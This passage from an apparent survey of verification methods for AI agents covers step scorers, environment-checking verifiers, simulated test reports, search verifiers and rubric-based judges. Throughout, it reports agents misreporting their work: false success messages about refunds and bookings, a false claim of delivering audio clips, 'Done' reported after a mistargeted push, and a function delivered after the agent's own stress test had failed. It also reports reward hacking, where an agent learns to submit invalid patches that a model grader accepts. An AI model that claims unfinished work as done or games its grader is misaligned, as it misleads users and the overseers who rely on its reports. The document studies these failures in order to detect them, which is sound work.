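| Every step, judged by the agent's own model | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| Every step, untrained 4-billion-parameter scorer | 76.4% | 2.26 | 72.5% | 2.03 |
| Selected steps, the same untrained scorer | 76.9% | 1.20 | 73.6% | 1.17 |
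| Selected steps, trained scorer that writes criteria first | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |

The trained scorer triggered extra proposals at fewer than 4% of steps, or about one and a half times per task. It raised each agent's score by 1.7 points, or eight or nine tasks. If the reported spreads are standard deviations over three runs, these gains are about 1.8 and 2.5 standard errors. The DeepSeek result is also more reliable, because Zou and colleagues chose the MiniMax threshold using 202 of the tasks they later tested it on.

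Selective checking clearly uses less compute than checking everything, and it solved at least as many tasks. The benefit of training the scorer is harder to see in the success rates, since the untrained version was within a point for both agents. Training mostly reduced the number of checks. One trained version, which gave scores without writing criteria, checked only 0.45% of MiniMax's steps yet solved about seven more tasks than no checking at all. Those extra successes would have come from roughly 100 checks, a rate that seems high enough that luck probably played a part.

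The savings follow from how agents spend money. Let $x$ and $y$ be the costs of reading and writing in an ordinary attempt. The agent proposes $n$ actions at a share $c$ of its steps, rereading stored text costs a fraction $\alpha$ of the normal price, and better choices shorten the attempt by a fraction $z$. If scoring is free, the total cost is

$$(1-z)\left\{x\left[1+\alpha c(n-1)\right] + y\left[1+c(n-1)\right]\right\}$$

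Suppose reading makes up 80% of the cost, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the agent proposes three actions. An attempt with every step checked then costs 1.72 times as much as an ordinary one, so attempts would have to become 42% shorter to offset the extra cost. The largest reductions in length in the experiments were 17% and 19%. If the agent checks 5% of steps, an attempt costs 1.04 times as much, and a 3% reduction would be enough.

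The reported costs leave out the small scorer, although it has to read the history at every step to decide whether to intervene. Leaving it out is reasonable for a company with spare computing capacity and a much larger agent, but the omission would matter more if the agent were small.

Checking more steps can also reduce accuracy. On the 202-task subset, accuracy was 68.5% with no checking, 72.3% when the scorer without written criteria checked about 0.5% of steps, and 67.2% when it checked all of them. Zou and colleagues suspect that the scorer learned from very different alternatives and can't reliably separate the similar ones that a single agent proposes. In the pilot study, telling the agent about the verifier and instructing it to offer diverse options lowered success by more than five points.

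Because the same scorer decides when to look for alternatives and which one to take, it can miss a mistake. If it rates an early cancellation highly, the program cancels without searching for alternatives. A company could reduce this risk by requiring a search before any call it knows to be irreversible, whatever the call's score. Most tasks involve few such calls, so the rule would add little computation.

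## Checking the result in the environment

When an agent's record contains a false booking confirmation, a query to the booking database can reveal the error by showing which flight the customer holds. Several recent verifiers gather evidence this way after the agent has finished, by opening files, running programs, clicking through menus or searching the web.

### How a good record can hide a bad result

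*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer it had updated her reservation and refunded $686, when the database recorded neither. Advani looked for such cases in 9,876 attempts at τ²-Bench tasks by eight model families. Among failed attempts, 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks ended with a message that claimed success. The share was 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani identified these cases by phrases in the closing message, so the counts probably include agents that made the wrong change rather than none.

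He then asked five judge models to tell the false successes from real ones, using five prompts. Even with the full task specification, none scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Confident closing messages raised the judges' ratings whether or not the agent had done the work. A simple word-frequency classifier trained on labelled attempts reached 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks, so the records contained signs of failure that the judges missed.

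Other failures leave no sign in the record. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to turn on "Do Not Disturb" on an Ubuntu desktop. The agent opened the notification panel and clicked the switch, and the panel closed. The next screenshot showed only the desktop, and the agent reported success even though the switch was still off.

Work can also be sound but end up in the wrong place. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". The pull request it was supposed to update tracked a different branch, in a contributor's own copy of the project, so the push did not update it.

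### How Agent-as-a-Verifier works

Agent-as-a-Verifier, built by Sun and colleagues, starts with the task, the record, the final answer and a copy of the environment as the agent left it. Six prompted models with separate jobs collect evidence, and an ordinary program turns that evidence into a verdict by fixed rules, so no model can award a pass by itself.

1. An extractor rewrites the attempt as a graph of claims, in which arrows show which claims rely on others. The final claim is that the agent delivered what the task asked for. The extractor works before any checks run, so their results can't influence which claims it lists.
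2. A compiler lists the requirements for each claim. For the final claim, it sees only the task and some information about the environment before the agent started. Since it never sees the agent's account, the agent can't replace the real goal with an easier one, such as passing the tests it was given.
3. A critic looks for gaps by imagining a situation that meets every requirement but fails the task. It also looks for excessive strictness by imagining a correct result that breaks a requirement. The compiler repairs the list, for up to four rounds.
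4. For each requirement, one model proposes a check, another runs it and a third audits the result. The auditor can order the check to run again.
5. The program combines the audited results into a verdict.

Each requirement specifies whether settling it takes evidence from the environment or whether the record is enough. The rules for the final claim are as follows, from the best verdict to the worst.

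| Evidence about the task's requirements | Verdict |
|---|---|
| All hold, on conclusive evidence | Verified |
| All hold, but some of the evidence is limited | Supported |
| Some can't be checked, and the rest hold | Partial |
| A check failed to finish, or all the evidence comes from the record | Unverified |
| Conclusive evidence shows that a mandatory requirement is broken | Refuted |

When the code cannot be run, a careful reading of it counts as limited evidence, which can support a claim but never refute it. An intermediate claim is only as strong as the weakest claim it relies on. The final claim is an exception, because an agent can reach a correct result by a faulty argument.

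### The flight booking

Suppose the airline allows cancelling and rebooking, and the agent booked the wrong date. The compiler might derive four conditions from the customer's request and the policy: she has one active reservation for the next day, the old ticket is cancelled, the charge went to a payment method in her profile, and she agreed before anything changed. A database query checks the first three. The query returns the wrong date, so the verdict is "refuted", regardless of what the agent told her.

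A verifier still needs the record to check the fourth requirement, because the customer's consent appears only in the conversation. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes a check that did not use the record. Two agents tried to deliver audio clips without permission, and the tool rejected both attempts. One agent admitted this, while the other claimed it had delivered the clips. Both later got permission and completed the delivery, so a check of the final state gave both full reward.

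Querying the database doesn't help judge the attempt that upgraded the ticket, because the policy is unclear about whether that approach is allowed. On a live booking system, the query also can't be used to choose among four finished attempts, but it can still catch a wrong date while the customer is in the chat.

### Choosing among attempts

Sun and colleagues tested the system on the Terminal-Bench attempts mentioned earlier. The published data contained only records, so they replayed each attempt's commands in a fresh container to rebuild its final state, which may have introduced some errors. Only the 36 mixed tasks, those with both passing and failing attempts, test the selector.

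| Selector | All 89 tasks | 36 mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, GPT-5.6 Luna | 74 | 24 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, best published setting | about 78 | about 28 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier, GPT-5.6 Luna | 80 | 30 |
| Perfect selector | 86 | 36 |

The first and third rows use the same model, so the six-task difference comes from the method. The lead over the best published setting is only two tasks, which could easily be luck. The scoring also slightly favours Agent-as-a-Verifier, because Sun and colleagues count a task as solved if any attempt tied for first place passes, and five verdicts produce more ties than finely graded scores do. A real selector would sometimes pick a tied attempt that fails.

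Checking an attempt took tens of minutes, while a stock coding agent needed about three minutes to produce one. A user could make several more attempts in the time it takes to check one, but this would mostly raise coverage, which was already 86 of 89 here. The shortfall was in selecting a correct attempt.

### Evidence that the agent produced

The system failed to pick a passing attempt on six of the mixed tasks. On two, it verified a wrong attempt because it relied on something the agent had produced. On two others, it refuted the only passing attempt because it read a clause of the task too literally. On the last two, it couldn't run the decisive checks. For one of these, checking the outlines of cells in an image required an image model that the verifier's isolated environment couldn't run.

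The first kind of error is the most worrying, because it produces a false pass that looks well supported. One task asked for the document that ranked fifth in similarity to a query, and the agent computed the ranking incorrectly. The verifier checked the delivered document against the agent's own ranking and verified the attempt because they matched. In another task, db-wal-recovery, the verifier checked the recovered contents against a database that the agent had repaired. These checks only test whether the agent's work is consistent with itself, so a wrong result can pass them.

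A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, did not repeat the ranking error. It treated the ranking only as something the agent had reported and gave the verdict "partial". But it made the same mistake as the weaker model on the repaired database. It also rejected a correct video-processing program for importing Python's standard `sys` module, because the task had named only three other packages.

*StateAct* (2026) applies a stricter rule about evidence to an agent that operates a computer. When the agent reports that it is finished, a separate checker, given only the task and access to the machine, must find the file or record that the task names. It rejects evidence found only in side files that the agent created. This would stop an agent from passing because of a log it wrote, but it wouldn't help with the repaired database, which is part of the work under review. To check that repair, the verifier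 needs a source that the agent never touched, such as a copy of the damaged files from before the attempt.

### An attempt that passed the tests

Agent-as-a-Verifier also refuted an attempt that the benchmark had passed. The task was to write a function that finds the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of a small matrix $A$ and a matching eigenvector $v$, with $Av$ and $\lambda v$ equal to within a small tolerance. The function also had to be faster than a standard routine.

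For a two-by-two matrix with top row $(a, b)$, the agent used the formula $v = (b, \lambda - a)$. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but a computer keeps only about 16 digits. After trying 4,083 matrices, the verifier found one in which $a$ is about $-5.4 \times 10^{23}$ and $\lambda$ differs from it by less than one. The computer stores both as the same number, so it computes $\lambda - a$ as zero. The second entry of $\lambda v$ is then 0, but the second entry of $Av$ is 0.53.

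The benchmark could not have detected this. Its two correctness tests use the same matrix for each size, with ordinary random entries. Its speed test generates 100 more matrices of each size but doesn't check the answers.

Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, which usually means exploiting a flaw in the scoring, but it could also be an ordinary numerical bug that the tests missed. The agent was pursuing speed, as the task required, and the formula fails only on unusual matrices. Their account doesn't show that the agent chose the formula because the tests were weak. But the agent delivered the function unchanged after its own later stress test had reported a failure on a two-by-two matrix, which does count against it.

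Either way, the function violates the requirement as written, and the verifier saved an example of the violation that anyone can rerun. But the benchmark counts this attempt as correct, so it scores the verifier's refutation as a false fail.

### Checking while the agent works

The agent can also submit claims to the same verifier as it works, and the verifier returns a counterexample when it refutes one. On two of the three benchmarks below, when an agent tried to stop without a certificate, the program sent it back to work, up to three times for each final claim. On the third, CyberGym, the agent must produce an input that crashes a vulnerable program but not the repaired version.

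| Benchmark | Tasks | Agent alone | With verifier | Solved only with verifier | Solved only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, public problems | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 | 6 |
| CyberGym, selected tasks | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 | 3 |

Each agent tried each task only once. If the verifier made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 6 would occur about 5% of the time, and a split of 3 to 0 would occur 25% of the time. But the combined split of 30 to 9 is hard to attribute to luck.

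On one FrontierMath problem, the agent's first answer was wrong by about $10^{-15}$, too little for ordinary numerical calculation to detect. The verifier used algebra to show that the answer was wrong, and the agent corrected it. Without the verifier, the agent gave the same wrong answer and kept it.

The verifier made the runs take about ten times as long. Sun and colleagues didn't test what the agent could do alone with that much extra time, or with a plain instruction to check its work and continue. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra effort rather than the evidence.

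### Inspecting a graphical interface

Cui and colleagues built VAGEN, a verifier for agents that work through a screen. It starts with the evidence that takes the least work to gather, which is the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions that omits the agent's plans. If these aren't enough to judge the result, it opens earlier screenshots. It acts on the machine, by running commands or using the mouse and keyboard, only if those aren't enough either.

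In the "Do Not Disturb" case, the earlier screenshots showed the switch off and then the empty desktop. The verifier saw a notification on the current screen, which made success doubtful. It opened the panel, found the switch off and confirmed this with system commands.

The main test used 361 OSWorld tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both agent and verifier. Cui and colleagues had two people review the roughly 160 attempts that the benchmark's scripts had failed, and both reviewers judged 34 of them correct. In one of these, the agent had named a photo "Mount Huashan.jpg", which was not on the script's list of accepted names. VAGEN matched the corrected labels 92.9% of the time, compared with 84.7% for a judge that read the actions and the last 15 screenshots. The reported figures imply that the judge passed about 24% of wrong attempts, while VAGEN passed about 11%.

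When Cui and colleagues removed the tools for acting on the machine, VAGEN did about as well as the judge. The mouse and keyboard mattered more than the ability to run commands. Checking took more than half as many steps as doing the task, with VAGEN averaging 17 steps and the agent 29.

A newer verifier, *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), can also leave a result undecided. It separates attested evidence, such as a saved file, from asserted evidence, such as the agent's completion message. VeriCUA can use asserted evidence to choose where to look, but not to conclude that the agent met a requirement. It inspects the application before listing the requirements, for example to find where a notes app stores its notes. It marks a requirement as unmet only if it has evidence from at least two separate checks.

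In the results below, all the verifiers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the benchmarks' scripts supplied the ground truth. Attempts on which VeriCUA abstained count as rejected.

| Verifier | AndroidWorld: correct attempts passed | AndroidWorld: wrong attempts passed | OSWorld: correct attempts passed | OSWorld: wrong attempts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that reads the record | 69.7% | 15.4% | 75.0% | 27.9% |
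| Script written by a model | 84.8% | 16.9% | 78.1% | 25.9% |
| VeriCUA | 87.9% | 7.7% | 71.3% | 13.9% |

The model-written scripts also queried the machine, but they passed about as many wrong attempts as the judge did, so access to the environment is not enough by itself. A script written in advance may check the wrong place, and it can't follow up on an unclear result.

On OSWorld, VeriCUA passed half as many incorrect attempts as the judge but rejected slightly more correct ones, which is usually a good trade for best-of-N. For an agent that solves each task 30% of the time, the earlier formula gives a limit on delivered success of 54% with the judge's error rates and 69% with VeriCUA's.

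### Repeating a check without changing the evidence

A verifier that acts on the machine may change it. If it turns on "Do Not Disturb" while looking for the switch, the next check will find the task done, even if the agent never did it. This matters when a program runs several checks of the same attempt and takes a vote. Resetting the machine between checks is slow and unreliable.

Cui and colleagues restrict the verifier to actions that only inspect, such as reading a file or opening a page, so that it doesn't change the environment. Several checks can then run one after another on the same machine. Voting over these checks improved VAGEN's accuracy more than it improved the other verifiers'. Without the restriction, the results were only slightly worse, because the verifier rarely changed anything important.

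However, only a prompt and a second model enforced the restriction, and either can fail. Some inspection also has side effects, such as marking an email as read when it is opened. Cui and colleagues recommend limited permissions and an isolated environment for real use. For the airline, a read-only database account would let any number of checks run safely, though any misunderstanding of the policy would still affect all of them.

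### When the test report is a prediction

Some software projects are so hard to install that running their tests is impractical. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces the running program with language models. The agent reads and edits real files, but when it runs code, a model predicts the output. When it submits a patch, another model predicts the test report and then whether the patch passes. Both models were trained on records of real executions.

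To choose among eight attempts, the program obtains three predicted reports for each and submits the attempt with the best average. On SWE-bench Verified, this raised the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter agent from 55.0% to 68.2%, as measured by the real tests. Two earlier verifiers that judged the record directly reached 59.4% and 59.6% on the same attempts.

According to the published prompts, the model that predicts the report receives the official tests and the correct patch. A developer with a new bug has neither, so the 68.2% doesn't show what selection could achieve in ordinary use. Even with this help, the predicted verdict matched the real one only about 75% of the time for the 32-billion-parameter version and 77% for a larger one. Judging from the reported error rates, each version predicted a pass for about 27% of the patches that failed the real tests.

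A real test run can reveal something nobody expected, such as a conflict with a distant part of the project. A predicted report looks like the output of a test program, but it contains only what the model can infer from the text it is given. Writing the report may still help the model reason, since writing out the reasoning first raised accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2% in one comparison.

Predicted results also mislead the agent while it works. The MiniMax-M2.1 model resolved 68.4% of the issues when it actually ran its commands, but 60.2% when the better of the two prediction models supplied their output.

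Training optimizes against a predicted verdict even more strongly than best-of-N does. When the weaker version of the model, which did not reason first, supplied the reward, the agent's attempts suddenly became much shorter because the agent had learned to submit quick, invalid patches that the model marked as correct.

### Confirming what a search found

A search agent usually only reads web pages, so its verifier can search the same web without changing anything. Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) studied how much easier it is to confirm an answer than to find it in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*. In one of their examples, from a set of hard search questions called BrowseComp, the agent must identify a video game released in 1992. The first game in its series appeared in a famous record book, the third inspired a later sequel and the fifth was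 the first with a Chinese dub. Finding the game may require looking through hundreds of candidates, but the verifier can check a proposed title against each condition with a few searches.

The model GLM-4.5 used the following numbers of search calls per question.

| Questions | To find an answer | To verify one |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 75.3 | 18.0 |
| BrowseComp-zh, in Chinese | 48.3 | 9.0 |
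| GAIA | 17.4 | 10.6 |

The verifier is the same agent with a different prompt. It lists the conditions in the question, searches for evidence on each, and scores the answer by the share of conditions it can confirm. On three samples of 100 BrowseComp questions, at least one of eight attempts was correct for 48% of questions. Majority voting selected a correct answer for 31%, and choosing the answer with the highest verifier score did so for 39%, closing almost half of the gap between 31% and 48%.

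Verification also used fewer searches than making more attempts. Raising GLM-4.5's accuracy from 30% to 40% took about 100 extra calls with verification, compared with about 500 with more attempts and voting. In the largest configuration, with 32 attempts and four checks of each, accuracy rose from 19% to 54%. Only part of this gain came from the verifier, since making the agent search for longer had already raised accuracy to 27%, and voting over 32 attempts had raised it to 41%.

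A model that is good at finding answers may still be bad at checking them. Tongyi DeepResearch, a model built for long searches, was a poor verifier. Zeng and colleagues had GLM-4.5 check its answers instead, which helped raise Tongyi DeepResearch's accuracy from 43% to 69%.

The score treats a condition with no evidence the same as one that the evidence contradicts, a weakness that Agent-as-a-Verifier avoids. If a question has five conditions, an answer that clearly violates one of them scores 0.8, and so does a correct answer for which one condition is true but undocumented.

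A verifier can also lose its advantage by answering the whole question again. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026) found that a research verifier tended to do this unless the program first split the check into small questions. When it re-answered the whole question, it repeated the original agent's mistakes and accepted many wrong answers. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a research system that gives each verifier only one claim, the evidence for it and the relevant requirement. The system withholds the rest of the agent's work, which might lead the verifier to adopt the same assumptions.

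### When confirming is as hard as finding

The advantage shrinks when a question has no independent conditions to test. One question in xbench-DeepSearch, another set of search tasks, asks for the maximum context length of OpenAI's codex-1 agent. Confirming the answer, 192,000 tokens, requires the same lookup as finding it. On xbench-DeepSearch, a vote over eight attempts by GLM-4.5 was right 67.6% of the time, and adding the verifier raised this only to 68.0%.

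Claims that a list is complete are even harder to check. *Grading the Graders* (2026) gives an example in which a system proposed $a = 2$ for a problem whose full answer was 0 and 2. Substituting 2 into the problem confirmed that it worked, but could not reveal the missing 0 because the system had not proposed it.

Many research requests have this form. *DeepSearchQA* (2026) includes a question about which non-portable games consoles had a 32-bit processor and sold more than 100 million units. A verifier can quickly test each console on the agent's list, but to find a missing one it has to search again through all the consoles that might qualify. A claim that something doesn't exist, such as "no study has tested this", poses the same problem.

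The difficulty of checking depends on whether the environment can list every option. To check the flight agent's claim that a customer's new flight is the cheapest one tomorrow, the verifier can get every flight and its price with a single query to the airline's database. If the claim covered all airlines, the verifier would have to work out which websites to search, and it could miss the same ones that the agent missed.

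## Writing criteria for tasks that have no test

A verifier needs a list of things to look for before it can query a database or open a file. Agent-as-a-Verifier writes a new list for every attempt, and the whole check takes tens of minutes. A program can avoid much of that work by using a rubric, a list of criteria written in advance and used for many attempts. The criteria can come from the agent's own model, a record of past failures or an expert.

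### Judges written by the agent's own model

In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026) describe SelfSuite, a Microsoft method in which the agent's model writes its own verifier. For each setting, such as an airline's support desk, the model reads the public policy, the tool descriptions and three sample tasks without answers. It then writes one to three judges, each a prompt about one criterion, such as whether the final state is right or whether the agent followed the policy. The model also chooses how to combine the judges' scores, what score counts as a pass and which judges can veto an attempt. The program then uses this suite unchanged.

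For every task:

1. The agent attempts the task, with up to five lessons from earlier tasks in its prompt.
2. The model turns the instruction into a brief, which lists conditions for success with supporting quotations. A second check drops any condition that the public material doesn't support.
3. The program reads back the final state of the environment with queries that change nothing, and gives the results to the judges as evidence.
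4. The judges score the attempt. If it fails, the program condenses their reasons into one instruction, and the agent tries once more.
5. The program submits an attempt that passed. If neither passed, it keeps the first unless the second scores more than 0.30 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1.
6. The program saves new lessons and records whether the old ones preceded a pass or a failure.

The same model does all of this work, so no stronger grader is involved.

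### The flight booking

One suite the model wrote for the airline tasks of τ²-Bench had two judges, one for the final state and one for the policy and the customer's confirmation. An attempt's score was the lower of the two judges' scores, and it had to reach 0.99 to pass.

Suppose the airline allows cancelling and rebooking, and the agent's first attempt books the wrong date. The read-back shows the wrong date in the database, so the final-state judge fails the attempt, and the feedback describes the mismatch. If the second attempt gets the customer's consent and books the right date, it passes and the program submits it.

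Now suppose the first attempt was correct, but the policy judge gives it 0.5 because of uncertainty about whether the agent may cancel a ticket in order to rebook. The final-state judge gives 1, so the attempt fails with 0.5. On the second attempt, the agent refuses the request. The policy judge gives 1 but the final-state judge gives 0.2, so the program keeps the first attempt, and the false fail only wastes some computation.

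The program needs a simulator to choose between the two attempts afterwards. On the airline's live system, the suite could still prompt the agent to repair a wrong booking, but the rule that protects a good first attempt would no longer work, because the second attempt might already have undone the first.

### Results with and without labels

The main test used GPT-5.5 and five sets of 50 tasks. Half of each set came from τ²-Bench and half from AppWorld, where the agent writes code to operate simulated apps. Asgari and colleagues also tested Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), which builds a written playbook of lessons from the agent's experience.

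| Method | Labelled tasks per setting | τ²-Bench | AppWorld | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 0 | 74.4% | 78.4% | 76.4% |
| ACE | 0 | 71.2% | 91.2% | 81.2% |
| SelfSuite | 0 | 78.4% | 86.4% | 82.4% |
| ACE, playbook started from labelled tasks | 10 | 77.6% | 90.4% | 84.0% |
| SelfSuite, calibrated | 10 | 79.2% | 89.6% | 84.4% |

Without labels, SelfSuite beat the plain agent by 6.0 points, with a 95% interval that barely includes zero (−0.3 to 12.3). With ten expert labels per setting, the gain was 8.0 points (2.2 to 13.8).

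A separate test on other sets of tasks removed one component at a time. The full method solved 89.5% of these tasks and the plain agent 81.7%. Removing the retry lowered the success rate by 7.8 points, SelfSuite's entire advantage over the plain agent. On τ²-Bench, it lowered the rate by 14.9 points and left SelfSuite below the plain agent. Replacing the separate judges and the brief with one general critic made no clear difference, so having some check that triggers a second attempt seems to matter more than how finely the model divides the criteria.

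The retry probably adds less than the 14.9 points measured in the component test. Asgari and colleagues ran the calibrated suites five times on nearly every τ²-Bench task. In those runs, retries improved on the first attempts by 1.5 points in airline, 1.0 in retail and 4.6 in telecom, an average of about 2.6 points per task. The component test had only 18 or 19 τ²-Bench tasks in each set, and removing the retry may also have changed which lessons the program saved.

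### Why strict judges helped

In single runs with newly written suites, the judges passed 6% of airline tasks, 37% of telecom tasks and 64% of retail tasks, although the agent solved between 66% and 83% of the tasks. They passed at most ten wrong attempts in any setting but failed dozens or hundreds of correct ones. Retries still raised the success rate from 62.0% to 66.0% in airline, from 70.2% to 76.3% in telecom and from 81.6% to 83.3% in retail.

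As with best-of-N, a false fail does less harm here than a false pass. After a false fail, the agent tries again, and the correct first attempt is kept unless the second passes or scores much higher. Suppose an agent gets 70 of 100 tasks right at first and would fix 10 of the 30 failures on a second try. If the judge passes half of all wrong attempts, only about five of those ten get a second try. All ten get one if the judge fails every wrong attempt, even if it also fails most of the 70 correct ones. Retrying those correct ones uses extra compute and carries a small risk of replacing a good attempt.

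It is fairly easy to make a judge strict, but the judge must also pass the second attempt, or score it higher, when that attempt is better. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, found that the strongest judge in a test on airline and retail tasks caught all 11 forbidden database changes once it had the policy text, but also failed most of the correct attempts. That judge would be nearly useless as a filter on single attempts, but it might help in a retry loop.

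A company also cannot count on getting a strict suite. The airline suite in the single run passed 6% of tasks, while the one in the later, larger runs passed 67.5%. The same model had written both, and no expert label had changed either one.

### Where retries gained little

The larger runs also measured the judges' errors and how much a perfect choice between the attempts would have gained.

| Setting | Correct attempts failed | Wrong attempts passed | First attempt | Delivered | Best attempt always chosen |
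|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 26% | 39% | 62.5% | 64.0% | 66.0% |
| Retail | 25% | 53% | 83.2% | 84.2% | 88.5% |
| Telecom | 23% | 13% | 75.0% | 79.6% | 84.2% |
| AppWorld, standard tasks | 23% | 29% | 89.3% | 90.8% | 91.1% |

The retry gained the most in telecom, where the judges passed the fewest wrong attempts, and it recovered half of the headroom there. In retail, the judges passed more than half of the wrong attempts, and the retry recovered about a fifth of the headroom.

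The retry added little on AppWorld, because the agent sees an error as soon as its code fails and can fix it within the same attempt. Removing the retry lowered scores by only 3.2 points on AppWorld's standard tasks and 1.4 on its harder ones. In the main test, SelfSuite beat the plain agent by 8 points on AppWorld, but ACE beat the plain agent by nearly 13 without any suite of judges, so most of SelfSuite's improvement probably came from saved lessons. A judge's feedback can give an agent new information when it breaks an airline's policy, because that usually produces no error message.

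In Claude Opus 4.8's telecom run, SelfSuite solved 73.7% of the tasks, and always choosing the better attempt would have raised that by 18.4 points. But the judges scored correct attempts 0.01 lower on average than wrong ones, so their scores could not guide the choice. Asgari and colleagues link this failure to self-evaluation, because a model that misreads a task can write the same misreading into its judges and apply it again when it grades. The telecom tasks were possible to judge, since GPT-5.5's judges scored correct attempts 0.29 higher than wrong ones. However, this was a single run with a single suite, and Opus may simply have written a poor suite.

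SelfSuite was also weak on the airline tasks. In single runs on all 50, it solved one more task than the plain agent when both used GPT-5.5, and one fewer when both used Opus. Asgari and colleagues suggest that the airline's policy is so dense that a slightly wrong judge or lesson does more harm than good.

### Ten labels from an expert

A company that installs an agent could have an expert grade its first few tasks. Asgari and colleagues simulate this with the benchmark's labels for ten tasks per setting, which they leave out of the scored tests. The calibration procedure uses six of these tasks to propose changes to the suite. It can drop a judge, add or remove a veto, or change the passing threshold or the rule for combining scores, but it can't write new criteria. It accepts a proposal only if the changes improve agreement with the labels on the other four tasks without adding false passes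 or false fails.

Calibration changed only the retail suite, because the proposed airline change reduced agreement with the labels and the other suites already matched every label on their four tasks. Calibrated SelfSuite scored 2.0 points higher than the uncalibrated version, but four fifths of that gain came from AppWorld, where the labels had changed nothing. The AppWorld difference must come from luck, including which suite the model happened to write, so the test provides little evidence about the value of calibration.

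The change to the retail suite also shows how little can be learned from four tasks. Calibration removed a judge that checked the policy. When the lowest score decides whether an attempt passes, removing a judge can only let more attempts pass. The agent solves more than 80% of retail tasks, so four tasks contain on average less than one failure that could expose a new false pass. In the larger runs, this suite passed a higher share of wrong attempts than any other.

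An expert's labels can also go into the agent's memory. ACE scored 2.8 points higher when its playbook started from the ten graded attempts, though this gain was within the noise. With that start, ACE matched calibrated SelfSuite.

### Requirements that nobody states

SelfSuite can remove an unsupported condition from its brief, but it has no step for finding one that the model overlooked. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such omissions matter, using 1,147 pairs of responses in which the worse one often looked better. Model judges that wrote their own criteria picked the better response about 58% of the time, and expert-written criteria raised accuracy by 27 points. Extra computing did not close this gap. The models listed explicit instructions well but missed implied ones. For example, a walking tour for elderly visitors needs rest breaks even if nobody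 asks for them. For the flight agent, an implied condition might be that the customer keeps the checked bag she has already paid for.

These were single responses, chosen because they were hard to judge, so the gap may be smaller for agents with a detailed written policy. A model can also write better criteria if it investigates first. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had an agent explore a software project and write a checklist for the issue, which was used to score patches without running any tests. Choosing patches this way resolved 54.2% of SWE-bench Verified issues with Qwen3-Coder-30B and beat the strongest alternative they tried by at least 3.5 points.

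Even good criteria are useful only if the judge is capable of applying them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tested learned rubrics for judging writing and found that weak judges could not use them to tell expert human work from a model's.

### Criteria from past failures

DeepVerifier, the research verifier from *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, bases its criteria on mistakes that agents have made. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried 90 research tasks and got about half of them wrong. Two annotators compared each failed attempt with a human solution and listed 555 errors, or roughly 12 per failure. They sorted these into five classes with 13 subclasses. The largest class was errors in finding sources, which included consulting the wrong evidence and relying on generic searches. Reasoning errors, such as premature conclusions and invented claims, came next. The other classes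 were misunderstanding the problem, faulty actions and running out of steps.

Each class became a criterion with four levels. For sources, the top level requires targeted, high-quality evidence for all key claims, while the lowest describes vague or unsuitable sources and missing evidence. The verifier then works as follows:

1. A model summarises the attempt step by step, listing each source and what the agent took from it. The full records average 8.2 million tokens, too many for any model to read at once.
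2. It flags behaviour that matches a known type of failure.
3. It writes up to three yes-or-no questions, each tied to a source that could settle it.
4. A research agent looks up the answers.
5. A judge scores the original answer from 1 to 4. A score of 1 or 2 sends the agent back to work, with up to three instructions.

Suppose an agent names a researcher's earliest publication based on someone else's incomplete list. The verifier might flag the secondary source and generate a question about whether the researcher's own website lists an earlier paper.

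The reported accuracy figures on web questions from GAIA imply these error rates:

| Verifier | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without any lookups | 100% | 86% | 1.2 |
| Research agent without the small questions | 94% | 52% | 1.8 |
| DeepVerifier | 79% | 29% | 2.8 |

The last column is $t/f$, the factor by which a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is correct. DeepVerifier rejects more correct answers than the other two but has the highest ratio.

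In DeepVerifier's feedback loop, accuracy on all of GAIA rose from about 52% to a peak of 60.1% around the fourth round, then fell to 59% by the tenth. On BrowseComp it rose from 5% to 10%, then fell to 9%. In the early rounds, the agent corrects most of the wrong answers it can fix. The verifier keeps rejecting some correct answers, though, and the agent sometimes replaces these with wrong ones. The loop has no rule like SelfSuite's for keeping a good first attempt. Such a rule might prevent some of the late losses, but nobody has tested this.

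Some of the gain comes from the verifier helping to solve the question, not just from telling right answers from wrong ones. If its lookups reveal the correct answer, its instructions can suggest that answer to the agent. The gain depended on the model. With GPT-4.1, the loop raised accuracy on GAIA only from 29.5% to 32.5%.

All these questions had short answers. A full research report may make hundreds of claims, and three questions would test very few of them. A verifier could still use the failure classes to decide which claims to check first, such as those that rest on a secondary source.

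### Revising a rubric against labelled attempts

RubricForge also learns from mistakes, but the judge's rather than the agent's. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) start with a general rubric and have a judge apply it to labelled attempts. A model then reads the misjudged attempts with their true labels and rewrites the rubric. The program keeps a new version if it agrees with a separate set of labels at least as well as the best version so far. The final rubric for τ-bench had five criteria, including whether the agent fulfilled the request and got explicit confirmation from the customer.

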